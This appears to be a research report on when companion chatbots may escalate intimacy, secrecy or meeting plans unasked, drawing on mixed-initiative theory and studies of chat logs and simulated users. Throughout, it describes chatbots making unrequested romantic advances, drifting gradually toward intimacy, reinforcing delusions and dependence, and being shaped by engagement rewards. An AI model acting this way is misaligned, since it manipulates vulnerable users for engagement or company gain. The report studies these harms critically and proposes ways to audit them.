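# When conversational agents should take the initiative to escalate a relationship

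## What it means for a chatbot to deepen a relationship

A conversational agent is a program that talks with people in text or speech. Most now run on a large language model, a system trained on a huge body of text to continue a passage plausibly. Many people use these agents only for tasks. Others use one as a friend, partner or confidant, and some companies sell agents for that purpose. An agent in this role is called a companion. A person's relationship with a companion can grow closer over time, and either the person or the agent can take the steps that deepen it. Designers therefore have to decide which of those steps the agent may take unasked.

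Suppose a user tells an agent one evening that they are worn out after a long day. The agent could suggest a dinner that takes ten minutes to cook. It could say that the day sounds exhausting and ask what made it so long. Or it could say that it has been thinking about the user since morning and has fallen in love with them.

All three replies respond to the message, but they affect the relationship differently. The dinner suggestion leaves it unchanged. The sympathetic question is reciprocation, because the agent answers the user's mild mention of a feeling with equally mild concern. With the declaration of love, the agent goes first, since the user did nothing comparable.

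### Initiative and escalation

Taking the initiative means making the next move without the other party having asked for it. Useful assistants do this constantly, for example by suggesting dinner ideas, so initiative alone cannot be the whole problem when a chatbot escalates a relationship. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the system may take the next step, depending on who is better placed to. Under the best-known theory of such designs, whether the system should act depends on weighing the expected benefit of acting against the expected drawbacks.

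Escalation is a narrower idea: a move that deepens or widens a relationship beyond its present level. Users escalate too, and they sometimes ask the agent to. The doubtful case is unrequested escalation, where the agent starts it and the user has neither asked for it, nor made the same move first, nor permitted it in advance. Permission in advance, or standing permission, can come from a setting, a chosen persona or an explicit instruction. Someone who has set up a romantic partner and told it to be forward has permitted the declaration of love. Someone who opened a homework helper has not. (Plenty of real conversations are harder to sort, since a joke or a hint may or may not count as a first move.)

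In customer service and safety work, to "escalate" a conversation is to pass it to a human. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the word that way when describing OpenAI's plans for chats in which a user seems at risk of physical harm. In what follows, "escalation" never has that meaning.

This report examines three kinds of escalation. Intimacy covers declarations of love, sexual talk and the smaller steps towards them, which change what the user and the agent say to each other. Secrecy covers asking for a secret, offering one, or suggesting that the user keep the conversation from other people, and it changes what the user says to everybody else. In-person plans cover any proposal to meet. They go further still, because the user may go somewhere and wait for an agent that has no body and cannot come.

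### How people do it

Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, is psychologists' standard account of how two people become close. In this theory, a relationship grows in breadth and depth. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises breadth as the variety of topics, the detail within each and the time spent on them, and depth as how personal the information seems. Two new colleagues might talk about the commute and the canteen for weeks. Then one mentions a worry about money and sees how the other responds. If the other listens and offers something comparable, the next disclosure can go a little further. If the other changes the subject, the first can retreat, having lost little. People become close through many such small disclosures, each adjusted to the response to the last one.

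According to earlier research reviewed in *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), disclosure and liking reinforce each other. The paper also cites evidence that people tell chatbots more personal things over repeated sessions. So strictly matching how personal the user is being will not keep a relationship from deepening. A user who gets a kind answer about a tiring day may say something more private the next day, and another kind answer would match that more personal level.

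The declaration of love skipped dozens of steps and gave the user no chance to decline any of them. An agent can also reach the same level of intimacy gradually, over many turns, without any single step looking large. This gradual rise is drift, and a rule that checks only for large jumps will miss it.

### What an agent lacks, and what it has

An agent can produce all the sentences that an exchange of confidences requires, but it doesn't take the risk that a person takes in confiding something. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with sixteen people who had begun romances with AI companions as young adults. One of them had confided in his girlfriend, who told a friend, and the story spread through his whole circle. He found the agent safer. But the risk of exposure gives a confidence between people its weight and slows the pace at which they confide.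 An agent that writes "I have never told anyone this" exposes nothing, so it can start at any level of intimacy on the first evening.

A chatbot also gives up nothing later in the relationship. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025), Smith, Bradbury and Karney apply fifty years of research on close relationships to companion chatbots. They point out that chatbots make only superficial requests of their users, who never have to negotiate with them or sacrifice anything for them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants described his relationship with an agent as mostly one-sided, because he did most of the talking, told the agent what he wanted and did not really ask how "she" felt.

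The user can still feel a strong bond, and the absence of risk, if anything, makes the user less cautious too. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes in its review of the field that people tell agents highly personal things they would not tell another person. An agent need not disclose anything itself for the user to feel close to it. In *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on research in which closeness came largely from feeling understood and validated. This favours the second reply to the tired user, because if warm answers are enough to make people feel close, an agent can supply much of what they come for without taking the initiative.

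The agent does have memory. Stored details let it resume an intimacy where the last session left off, and users notice when this fails. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants didn't bother telling his companion about a quarrel with his mother, because its context kept breaking and he would have had to explain everything again. Constant availability also helps. Relationships between people are paced partly by absence, since people sleep, go to work and take hours to answer. One woman in the same study valued her companion because she never had to wait anxiously for a reply. Another began by chatting for about two hours at a time and ended up talking to hers from waking until she fell asleep.

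The company that owns the agent decides how forward it will be, and has money at stake in that decision. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) describes the usual pricing of companion apps, in which anyone can start for free but extra features, such as intimate and sexual conversation, are reserved for paying users. Because the company earns money when a user moves on to that kind of conversation, a flirtatious hint from the agent is also a sales pitch.

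### Companion apps and general assistants

Muldoon and Mullally wrote about apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Nomi, whose makers design them to simulate a continuing relationship by giving the agent a persona, a long memory and often a human-like face. The makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't promise such a relationship, but people use them as companions anyway. Of the sixteen people in Chen and Hiniker's study, six had their romance with a general assistant.

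Muldoon and Mullally estimate from October 2025 usage data that English-language companion apps had about 68 million monthly and 16 million daily users worldwide, with some double counting of people who use more than one app. In Britain, Enock and Margetts (2026) found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 20.2% of their 2,002 respondents had tried an AI companion such as Replika or Character.ai. That share is probably too high for the country as a whole, because they recruited online and 92.7% of their sample had used a chatbot, against 58% in another British survey they cite. Nearly a third of those who had tried a companion had done so only once or twice.

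Estimates of how many people use general assistants for companionship depend heavily on what the survey asks. When Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 what they used chatbots for, 4% said companionship and 10% said emotional support or advice (*Americans and AI 2026*). Three months later, the survey behind the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". That figure counts anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Only a fifth of that group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is closer to the February results. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute asked still more broadly about "emotional purposes". Its *Frontier AI Trends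 Report* (December 2025) found that 33% of respondents had used AI in this way in the past year and 4% did so daily.

Most of this seems to happen on general assistants. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI. Among the 27% in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Respondents could name several chatbots without saying what they used each one for, so these numbers are only suggestive. Still, rules written only for companion apps would probably miss most of the people concerned.

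Whether a user has given permission depends partly on the kind of product. Someone who chooses a romantic persona in a companion app may have given standing permission for romance, while someone who opens a general assistant to fix a spreadsheet plainly has not. But even on a companion platform, a user's reason for coming is a poor guide to the relationship that develops. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Only 11.8% picked companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own terms. It seems that many of them came for something else, such as a story, and ended up in what they described as a relationship. This kind of survey can't settle whether the user or the agent moved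 the interaction in that direction.

### How feedback shapes the reply

Training largely determines which of the three replies the tired user gets. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous range of writing, including recipes, sympathetic letters and romance novels. At this stage, it can produce any of the three replies. Developers then train it further on feedback, which makes some replies more likely than others.

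The simplest feedback comes from paid raters, who read a user's message with two possible replies and pick the better one. Companies can also collect user signals, such as a heart, a thumbs-up, a longer chat, or a return visit the next day. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and training needs a very large number of them, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a reply. It takes in the conversation and a candidate reply and outputs a single number.

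In a common version of the reward model, the gap between two scores determines the predicted odds that a rater would prefer one reply to the other. If the sympathetic question scores one point more than the dinner suggestion, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%. With a gap of two points, it is about 88%. The agent then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Over many rounds, the agent may learn to escalate in ways that raters enjoyed but nobody requested.

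A reward model can be trained to score responses against almost any goal. AISI's researchers built one to predict which responses would be most persuasive, and had a language model reply with the ones it scored highest. They found that training of this general kind, done after a model's basic training, raised persuasiveness more than making the model bigger did. A developer could use the same method to make a model more restrained, or to keep people in the chat.

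A developer can also have one language model grade another's replies by describing what to look for in ordinary words, adding examples, and asking for a score. Moore and colleagues did this with 391,562 messages from the chat logs of nineteen people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. For each of 28 kinds of behaviour, they had a Gemini model read a message along with the three before it and score the match from 0 to 10. For most behaviours, a score of seven or more counted as a match. On a sample of 560 that the researchers also labelled themselves, the model agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with one another (0.566 compared with 0.613, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers' agreement with one another was low enough to suggest that people disagree about such messages fairly often.

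A developer could write similar instructions for escalation, asking how intimate the user's last message was, how intimate the reply is and whether the user had invited the difference. The scores could be used to audit finished chats or as the reward in training. A window of three earlier messages would be far too short for either use. If a user asked for a romantic partner in March, a declaration of love in June would look unrequested, and gradual escalation over two hundred turns would look like a series of ordinary replies.

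## How mixed-initiative theory decides when to act unasked

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about how much a computer program should do on its own. Some wanted software agents that watched the user and acted for them. Others wanted better menus and displays, so that users could do things themselves and stay in control. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz argued that a program could combine the two, and worked out how it might decide when to step in. His theory was about office tasks, but researchers still build assistants on it, and it is the obvious place to look for a rule about when a companion may take the initiative.

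### The LookOut assistant

Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, tested his ideas on LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. He trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When the user opened a message, such as a colleague's proposal to have lunch on Thursday, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to look at their calendar or make an appointment. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked whether the user wanted an appointment. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in the day and time for the user to correct or save.

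Horvitz listed twelve principles, of which four matter most here. A system should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants. It should time its actions to fit the user's attention. When in doubt, it should ask, while taking into account that a needless question bothers the user. It should also limit the harm from poor guesses.

LookOut followed all four. If it couldn't tell which day a message meant, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. It waited longer to offer help when the message was longer, because Horvitz had measured how long people read before they wanted help. He wanted the system to behave like a "courteous butler". In one version, an animated character spoke to the user. If the user said "not now" or "go away", the character nodded and disappeared, and if the user said nothing, it made an apologetic gesture and left.

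### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes: the system acts or it doesn't, and the user wanted the act or didn't. The calculation is simpler with the differences between those values. Let p be the probability that the user wants the act. Let B be what a user who wants it gains if the system acts, and C what a user who doesn't want it loses. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

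p × B > (1 − p) × C

This rearranges to a threshold for p:

p > C / (B + C)

In an invented example, a user who wants a calendar suggestion gains 1 from it, and a user who doesn't loses 0.25, because closing a window takes a moment. The threshold is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2, so the assistant should make the suggestion even when it expects four users in five to dismiss it. Now suppose a user who wants a romantic advance also gains 1, but a user who doesn't loses 9. The threshold is then 9 / 10, or 0.9. If an agent made that advance to a thousand users at exactly the threshold, 900 would gain 1 each and 100 would lose 9 each, for a total of zero.

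Nobody has measured B or C for a romantic advance. If C were 3, the threshold would be 0.75, and if C were 50, it would be 0.98. Still, the example shows that the same theory can justify boldness about lunch and great caution about romantic advances, without a special rule for romance.

Errors in p also matter more when an unwanted action would do more harm. Suppose the agent overestimates p by 0.1 and acts when its estimate just reaches the threshold. On the same invented numbers, each calendar suggestion then loses the user 0.125 on average, and each romantic advance loses 1, eight times as much.

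The threshold for acting unasked depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold is higher then. It is lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more by going without help they want.

The assistant can also ask, which is usually less useful than doing a wanted thing but less annoying than doing an unwanted one. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a question about the calendar has a value of 0.8 to a user who wants the appointment and −0.05 to one who doesn't. The assistant should then do nothing when p is below about 0.06, ask when p is between 0.06 and 0.5, and act when p is higher. Without the option of asking, it would act whenever p was above 0.2 and otherwise do nothing.

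In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend Horvitz's approach to agents built on language models. They point out that doing nothing also has some value, because an agent that stays silent can keep watching and step in later. Their agent compares acting now with the best it could do by waiting. An agent that is 85% sure about a high-stakes action can often become surer by staying silent for a while.

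### How people received unasked help

Recent studies suggest that timing help and guessing what people need are hard even for ordinary tasks. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that follows what the wearer is doing and offers help, such as the time of the next bus as they approach a stop. Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life and marked the moments when they would have accepted help. The same volunteers then rated ProAgent's help for recorded situations. More than 85% agreed the timing was appropriate. Three-quarters found the help useful, and the same share said it was not intrusive, with the rest neutral.

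Those are good ratings, but people probably forgive a badly timed offer more easily when watching a recording than when crossing a road. The period in which a volunteer would have accepted a given piece of help was also short, averaging 2.8 minutes.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested unasked help in live work. Over five days, an assistant made 229 offers to improve the code of fifteen professional programmers. The programmers took up 52% of the offers made just after they had saved a finished piece of work. They took up 31% of the offers made just after they had turned down one of the AI's edits, and dismissed 62%. One programmer said these follow-ups felt "like advertisement". The assistant was the same in both cases, so timing seems to have mattered a great deal, although the offers also differed somewhat in content.

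*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to companionship. Its agent, PITCH, wrote to twelve graduate students every morning about their plans and every evening about how the day had gone, for a total of 336 conversations over 14 days. In an average conversation, students ignored the agent in 24.0% of their turns, went along with a suggestion in 8.6% and refused one in 2.5%. Counting only refusals would therefore give the impression that hardly anyone minded.

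PITCH also sometimes misjudged when to act. After one student said they had a migraine, it tried three more times to schedule a focused work session before they wrote "No thanks". It often replied before students had finished answering. One version of PITCH pursued a different specific goal each day, such as mindfulness or exercise. Judged by acceptance alone, that version did better than the plainer one, since students went along with it more often (10.5% of turns against 6.6%), but they also refused it more often (3.7% against 1.2%).

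Five of the twelve students also began sending PITCH updates it had not asked for, including the one about having lunch that gave the paper its title. Abbas and colleagues think the students felt accountable to it. The study did not compare PITCH with an agent that waited for students to write first, so the check-ins may not have caused the extra updates. But it's possible that a planning tool changed how these students related to it just by contacting them first twice a day.

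People also differ in what they want from an assistant, and it is hard to learn what a particular person wants. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained a small assistant on conversations with a thousand simulated people, then showed 34 real people pairs of replies to everyday situations. The participants preferred the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. They often rejected sensible suggestions for coming "too early" or "too late". The researchers had their assistant treat an ignored suggestion as negative feedback, but they warn that silence may only mean the user was busy.

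*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tests agents on when to join a group chat and reports that they tend to speak early. Users, though, generally prefer an assistant that takes little initiative at first and more as they get to know it, according to research reviewed by Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*. They add that evaluations often overlook whether users feel they consented to unsolicited actions.

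All of these studies concern help with tasks, and none had an agent declare love, ask for a secret or propose to meet. Applying Horvitz's theory to such moves relies on four premises that hold fairly well for calendar tasks: that the user already wants what the system offers, that asking bothers the user little, that the user can undo a wrong guess, and that the system weighs benefits and harms as the user would.

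### The wish may not exist before the offer

When a colleague proposes lunch on Thursday, LookOut's offer to add it to the calendar doesn't change whether the user wants it there. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) similarly defines proactivity as anticipating and filling gaps in the user's needs without an explicit request. Romantic interest is often different, because someone who has never thought of an agent as a partner may start to after it writes that it loves them. The probability that they want a romance might be 0.2 before the declaration and 0.6 after it, and it isn't obvious which number belongs in the formula.

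If the agent uses the later number, it can justify an advance by its skill at making people want one, so a more persuasive agent can justify more advances. The earlier number avoids this problem but rules out almost any advance to a user who has shown no interest.

*PRISM* (2026) sets a threshold much like Horvitz's, but it separates whether the user would accept help from whether they need it, which p combines. This distinction matters more for romance than for something like lunch, because a user may well accept a romantic advance they don't need.

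A defender of the theory could fairly say that people often find out what they want by being offered it. Yang and colleagues saw something similar when a volunteer might not mark a moment as one for a reminder to get up and move, yet find the reminder acceptable once it appeared. Many couples also began with an invitation that one of them had never considered. So creating a wish is not wrong in itself. But a person can judge a reminder to stand up by a concern they already had for their health. A declaration of love is harder to judge that way, because it may change the feelings that the user would judge it by.

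### Asking can be an escalation

An agent that asks "Shall we be partners?" when the user has done nothing to invite the question has already made an unrequested escalation. The user learns that a romance is on offer, has to accept it or turn it down, and can't return to the conversation as it was a minute earlier. The question is therefore not a cautious alternative to a declaration of love in the way that "Shall I add this to your calendar?" is a cautious alternative to adding it.

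In the formula, this makes asking almost as harmful as acting. If the advance keeps its invented values of 1 and 9, and the question has a benefit of 0.9 for a user who wants a romance and a harm of 8 for a user who doesn't, asking is the best option only when p is between about 0.90 and 0.91. For the calendar, the range was 0.06 to 0.5.

Tang and colleagues allow for this in principle, since they note that a question can have a "relational effect" apart from the information it brings in. Even questions about tasks can burden users. Yang and colleagues' volunteers often felt interrupted by a general question about whether they needed help, and preferred to get the bus time straight away. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how much agents can interrupt the user with requests. These agents did better than agents that asked whenever a question looked informative enough, for the same expected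 demand on the user's attention.

Saying no also takes effort. Students explained their circumstances in 39% of their refusals to PITCH. If people feel they should explain to a planning tool why they can't take a break, turning down a romance is probably harder for them.

The best solution is to ask in a way that implies no feeling. An app can ask every new user during setup whether they want a friend, a romantic partner or neither, which gives the agent clear standing permission to go by. Nobody takes the question as a confession, because the app asks everyone and there is no relationship yet for the question to change. If the same menu appeared while a user was describing their divorce, it would hint at romantic interest.

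Tang and colleagues would make permission a strict condition. In their model, the agent keeps a record of what the user has allowed, which changes only when the user verifiably grants, alters or withdraws a permission. Friendly behaviour doesn't count as permission, and no expected benefit can make up for a missing one. This improves on a bare threshold, under which a high enough p justifies anything. But the model still lets an agent ask for a permission it lacks. That is sensible when the agent wants to delete a file, but it also allows the agent to ask, "Shall we be partners?"

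### Some mistakes are permanent

A user can close LookOut's window or delete the appointment. They can also delete a declaration of love from a chat, but they will still know that the agent made it. The agent can't restore the earlier relationship by retracting the declaration, since "I only meant as a friend" is another statement about the relationship. The user also can't take back a secret they have revealed or recover the time they spent crossing town for a meeting.

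Many friendships survive an unwanted advance, and recovery might be easier with an agent, because the user can start again with one that remembers nothing and no mutual friend will hear about it. That is probably enough for a user who was only a little embarrassed, but a user who was attached to the agent would lose the companion and all their shared history. The users who would be hurt most by a wrong guess may therefore be the ones who talk to the agent most warmly, and so look most likely to welcome an advance. An agent that used an average value of C for everybody would underestimate the harm to these users.

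A designer can try to account for permanence by raising C. With C at 99, the threshold becomes 0.99, and the agent has to distinguish a 99% probability from a 97% one. Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that this is hard. Their assistant's decision to speak or stay silent matched what simulated users found acceptable 87.5% of the time when GPT-4.1, which had also helped produce the training data, played the users. The match fell to 40.4% when a Llama model played them. Real people are likely to differ from GPT-4.1 in more ways than another language model does.

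Tang and colleagues also rule out any act whose chance of severe harm exceeds a small fixed limit, whatever its expected benefit. This keeps large gains for many users from justifying serious harm to a few. The agent still has to estimate the chance of harm, but the designer no longer has to assign the harm a value to weigh against the benefit.

### Whose benefit counts

LookOut weighed the benefits and drawbacks for the user, and users could set the values it gave them or the thresholds for acting. Microsoft had little to gain from an unwanted lunch appointment, but a company that sells romantic conversation gains when a user agrees to escalate and loses only when a user minds enough to leave.

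Suppose such a company values a wanted advance at 3 and an unwanted one at -1. Its threshold is then 1 / 4, or 0.25, while the user's, on the earlier numbers, is 0.9. When p lies between the two, an advance benefits the company and harms the user on average. An agent that acts on the company's values instead of the user's will make these advances even if nobody at the company intends harm.

Competition discourages companies from annoying users, because annoyed users leave, but it won't necessarily bring the two thresholds together. A user who becomes more involved than they would have chosen to be stays, and looks the same as a satisfied customer in the company's records. Participants at a March 2026 workshop concluded that engagement alone is not a good enough measure of success, according to the *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju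 and colleagues, 2026). The report calls for long-term studies of how repeated interventions affect emotional attachment, among other things.

Even an honest company would have trouble learning the true costs to the user from its own records. Tang and colleagues explain that an agent can observe how a user reacts after it acts, but when it stays silent it doesn't find out whether the user wanted something. It also can't observe how a user who accepted an advance would have fared without it. They therefore treat trust, engagement and acceptance as evidence to interpret, and warn against maximising them automatically. Using expected benefit as the whole policy for companions would require better evidence.

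### Someone has to go first

A more general objection to this caution is that human friendships need someone to risk the first move. A companion that only reciprocates always leaves that to the user. Shy and lonely users may have the most to gain from a companion, but they are probably the least likely to start.

This is a good argument for first moves, but it leaves out a risk that people take and agents don't. Someone who tells a friend they are in love with them may lose the friendship, which limits how many people they say it to. An agent can write the same words to a million users in an evening, and only the users are hurt if it guesses wrong. Human practice therefore can't justify an agent's declaration of love.

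The argument is much stronger for small moves. A companion that asks how yesterday's job interview went has gone first. If the user would rather not talk about it, they can say "fine" and change the subject, without having to reject anyone. This is close to the calendar case, with a modest benefit and a low cost, and Horvitz's theory handles it well. Banning all initiative would lose these questions, and some users would miss them. (A message sent to a user who is away from the chat is a harder case, because it also interrupts whatever they are doing.)

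But a low threshold doesn't stop an agent's questions from gradually becoming more personal, because each small step can pass it. This drift is easier because users want more initiative from an assistant as they get to know it, and the agent's earlier questions are part of how they got to know it.

Tang and colleagues' version of the theory could in principle detect this drift, because an act's value depends on its effect on everything that follows, including the quality of the relationship as the user would judge it. To use it, an agent would have to predict what a user will be glad of in six months, which is difficult even for the user.

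## Telling who moved first

Someone reading a transcript to judge whether the agent went too far can check whether its message went beyond anything the user had shown, asked for or permitted by then. If it did, it was an unrequested escalation. This question is narrower than what the user will be glad of in six months, and a prediction about that is little help in judging a transcript. The test identifies who moved first, but not whether the move did any harm.

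### A working test

The test needs a rough scale. For intimacy, level 0 might be pure task talk, 1 everyday feelings, 2 friendship, 3 flirting, and 4 declared love or sexual talk. An auditor gives every message a level, then compares each of the agent's messages with the highest level the user has shown, requested or permitted so far. The user who was worn out after a long day is at level 1. The sympathetic question is also at level 1, so it passes, but the declaration of love is three levels too high.

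Secrecy and meetings need separate scales, because a user can declare love without asking to meet anyone. Permission can also lapse. If someone who flirted last month now says they would rather be friends, the limit drops to 2, whatever they wrote before.

A user who has set up a forward romantic partner has permitted level 4, so a declaration of love passes even on the first evening. Many personas are vaguer. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay chatbots, describes one whose set-up establishes only the characters' sexuality and that the user rooms with them. This suggests romance but doesn't establish it. An auditor should probably read such a permission narrowly, because a user who wants more can easily say so.

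Suppose a user asks for a love scene in which the agent plays an innkeeper and the user plays a knight. The innkeeper can declare love to the knight, because the user requested it. If the agent then drops the role and writes that it meant every word, it has addressed the user, who was at 0 outside the story. So the auditor has to track two levels, one inside the fiction and one outside. People don't always keep the two apart. One of the nineteen people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied was writing a screenplay and had the chatbot play a recurring character. This person developed romantic feelings after the chatbot produced love letters, though it might have passed the test at every turn.

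An ambiguous compliment is harder to judge. A user whose spreadsheet finally works writes, "You're amazing, I don't know what I'd do without you." This could be gratitude (1) or real affection (2 or even 3). The sensible rule is to assume the lower level. The agent can then reply "I'm glad it works," but "I feel close to you too" would be an escalation. If the user meant more, they lose little, since they can say it again more plainly.

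Such messages are common enough to cause trouble for any audit. In Moore and colleagues' study, three raters judged whether messages expressed romantic interest. All three agreed on only 11 of 20 user messages and 14 of 20 chatbot messages. The test depends on judging both the user's level and the agent's, and these small samples suggest that the user's may be harder to judge.

Drift is the hardest case. Suppose a user comes to an agent because they are sleeping badly and feel low about it (level 1). At turn 12, the agent says it now thinks of them as a friend, and the user says the same. At turn 30, it flirts, and the user flirts back. At turn 50, it says it loves them. Each move is only one level above the highest level the user had reached. An auditor who allows one level of slack because the labels are unreliable would pass all three.

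Each of the user's replies raises the limit for the agent's next move. A stricter count prevents this. If the user reached a level only by following the agent, the agent may stay there but may not use it as a base for going further. The declaration at turn 50 is then three levels above level 1, which the user reached unprompted, and that is more than any reasonable slack would allow. Users who enjoyed every step can still say "I love you" first, and the agent can answer.

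### Romance in the chat logs

Moore and colleagues automatically labeled 45,086 chatbot messages and 24,678 user messages in their logs as romantic. They report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages.

That figure is a ratio of odds, as the chart's caption shows. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, because about 22% of all the chatbots' messages were romantic, and 7.4 times 22% is more than 100%. By the paper's formula, the chance of at least one romantic chatbot message in any three is about 52%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that chance to about 89%. The formula treats messages as independent, but romantic ones tend to cluster, so the true baseline is probably lower than 52% and the increase larger.

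Either way, the effect is strong, as you would expect from an agent that reciprocates. But the calculation starts from a romantic message by the user, so it can't measure how often agents make a romantic move first.

The chatbots sent nearly twice as many romantic messages as the users, but that doesn't show that they led. A user who asks once for a romantic partner may get hundreds of romantic replies to ordinary messages. The labels also count roleplay between user and chatbot as romance, and they don't record permission. Two of the nineteen people supplied 48% of all the messages, so the totals may mostly describe a few relationships. When each person counts equally, the share of romantic chatbot messages falls from 22% to 9%.

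The paper's results section reports that all 19 logs contained messages in which participants expressed romantic interest, but its policy recommendations put the number of such participants at 15. The two counts probably use different thresholds. An appendix gives the share of participants with at least five such messages as 0.789, which is 15 of 19, so the other four may have had between one and four. In the validation sample, 3 of the 12 messages that the software marked as romantic were false alarms, so a few marked messages are weak evidence, and 15 is the safer number.

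Moore and colleagues also found that after a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages. This would matter a good deal if developers trained agents to prolong chats. But the study compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, and a message halfway through a 400-message chat has twice as many messages after it as one halfway through a 200-message chat. So the result mostly means that romantic messages occur in long conversations. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to reach romance. The analysis also doesn't adjust for differences between users, so a few people who were both romantic and talkative could produce much of the pattern.

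All nineteen people had come to some harm, and most had volunteered their logs for that reason. The logs therefore can't show how chatbots treat users in general, but they could show who first turned the conversation romantic in these cases. A researcher would find the first romantic message in each log, see who sent it, and check for any earlier request or permission. One participant began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Checking that log this way would show whether the participant or the chatbot first brought up romance.

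### Who keeps it going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, asked a similar question about delusions, using almost the same logs. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. They estimated the effect separately for the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on its own later messages. A version with no chatbot influence on users fitted the logs much worse.

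Users had the strongest immediate effect. A delusional message from a user sharply raised the odds of a delusional reply, but this influence halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages took 2.5 turns to halve, and it accumulated because new delusional messages arrived before the influence of earlier ones had faded. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds of a delusional reply, while the user's earlier messages multiplied them by about 1.3.

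If romance works the same way, users may often start the escalation, while the agent keeps the relationship at the new level after they have moved on. A test based on the highest level the user has ever shown would allow this. A safer test would let old permissions fade unless the user renews them or has set them deliberately. Whether romance does work this way is an open question, but it could be tested, because the model needs only a yes-or-no label for each message and Moore and colleagues already have those labels for romance.

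The logs can show only that some messages help predict others. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) could intervene because their users were simulated. They ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and simulated users with problems such as depression or a fear of abandonment. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on. The researchers then replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one, and continued both the original and the edited version.

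The calmer reply made the chatbot's next reply less concerning. The difference was modest, about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, but still detectable after five turns. This is better evidence than the logs provide that an agent's message can affect where a conversation goes. But the scores measured risks to mental health rather than intimacy, and the researchers had told the simulated users to try to provoke failures.

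### Simulated users who push for closeness

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject of companionship. It tested eight models from four companies in 800 simulated conversations of up to 12 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users: a student, an office manager who writes fiction, a lawyer and a retired widower. Each conversation began with an ordinary topic, such as homework or a difficult friend. In four of the five conditions, the user then escalated by treating the model as conscious, becoming attached to it, relying on it for decisions, or doing all three. In the fifth, the control, the user did none of these.

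Two other language model instances graded each reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals: whether the tested model accepted being treated as a person, returned affection, endorsed itself as a substitute for people, encouraged dependence, joined in repeated reassurance, raised emotional matters unprompted, and helped to invent a lasting identity for itself. A score of 0 meant the reply kept a boundary, 1 meant it was neutral, and 2 or 3 meant it reinforced the attachment. The table shows each model's average combined score from the main grader across all five conditions. The combined score leaves out the identity signal because the graders agreed on it too little.

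| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.3 chat | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| Grok 3 Fast | 0.99 |

The two GPT models' scores are too close to tell apart, as are those of the two Gemini models and Grok 4.1 Fast. Models from the same company mostly scored alike, whatever their size. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that each company's training matters more than model size.

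The Claude models scored highest, which could reflect bias because the main grader was Claude Sonnet 4, which also played the users. However, the second grader, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order. The graders disagreed much more about the size of the differences. The highest score was 7.1 times the lowest under Claude Sonnet 4's grading and 2.4 times under GPT-5.2's. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a score of 0 in 52.4% of cases and GPT-5.2 in only 8.9%, because GPT-5.2 tended to label replies neutral where Claude Sonnet 4 labeled them as boundaries.

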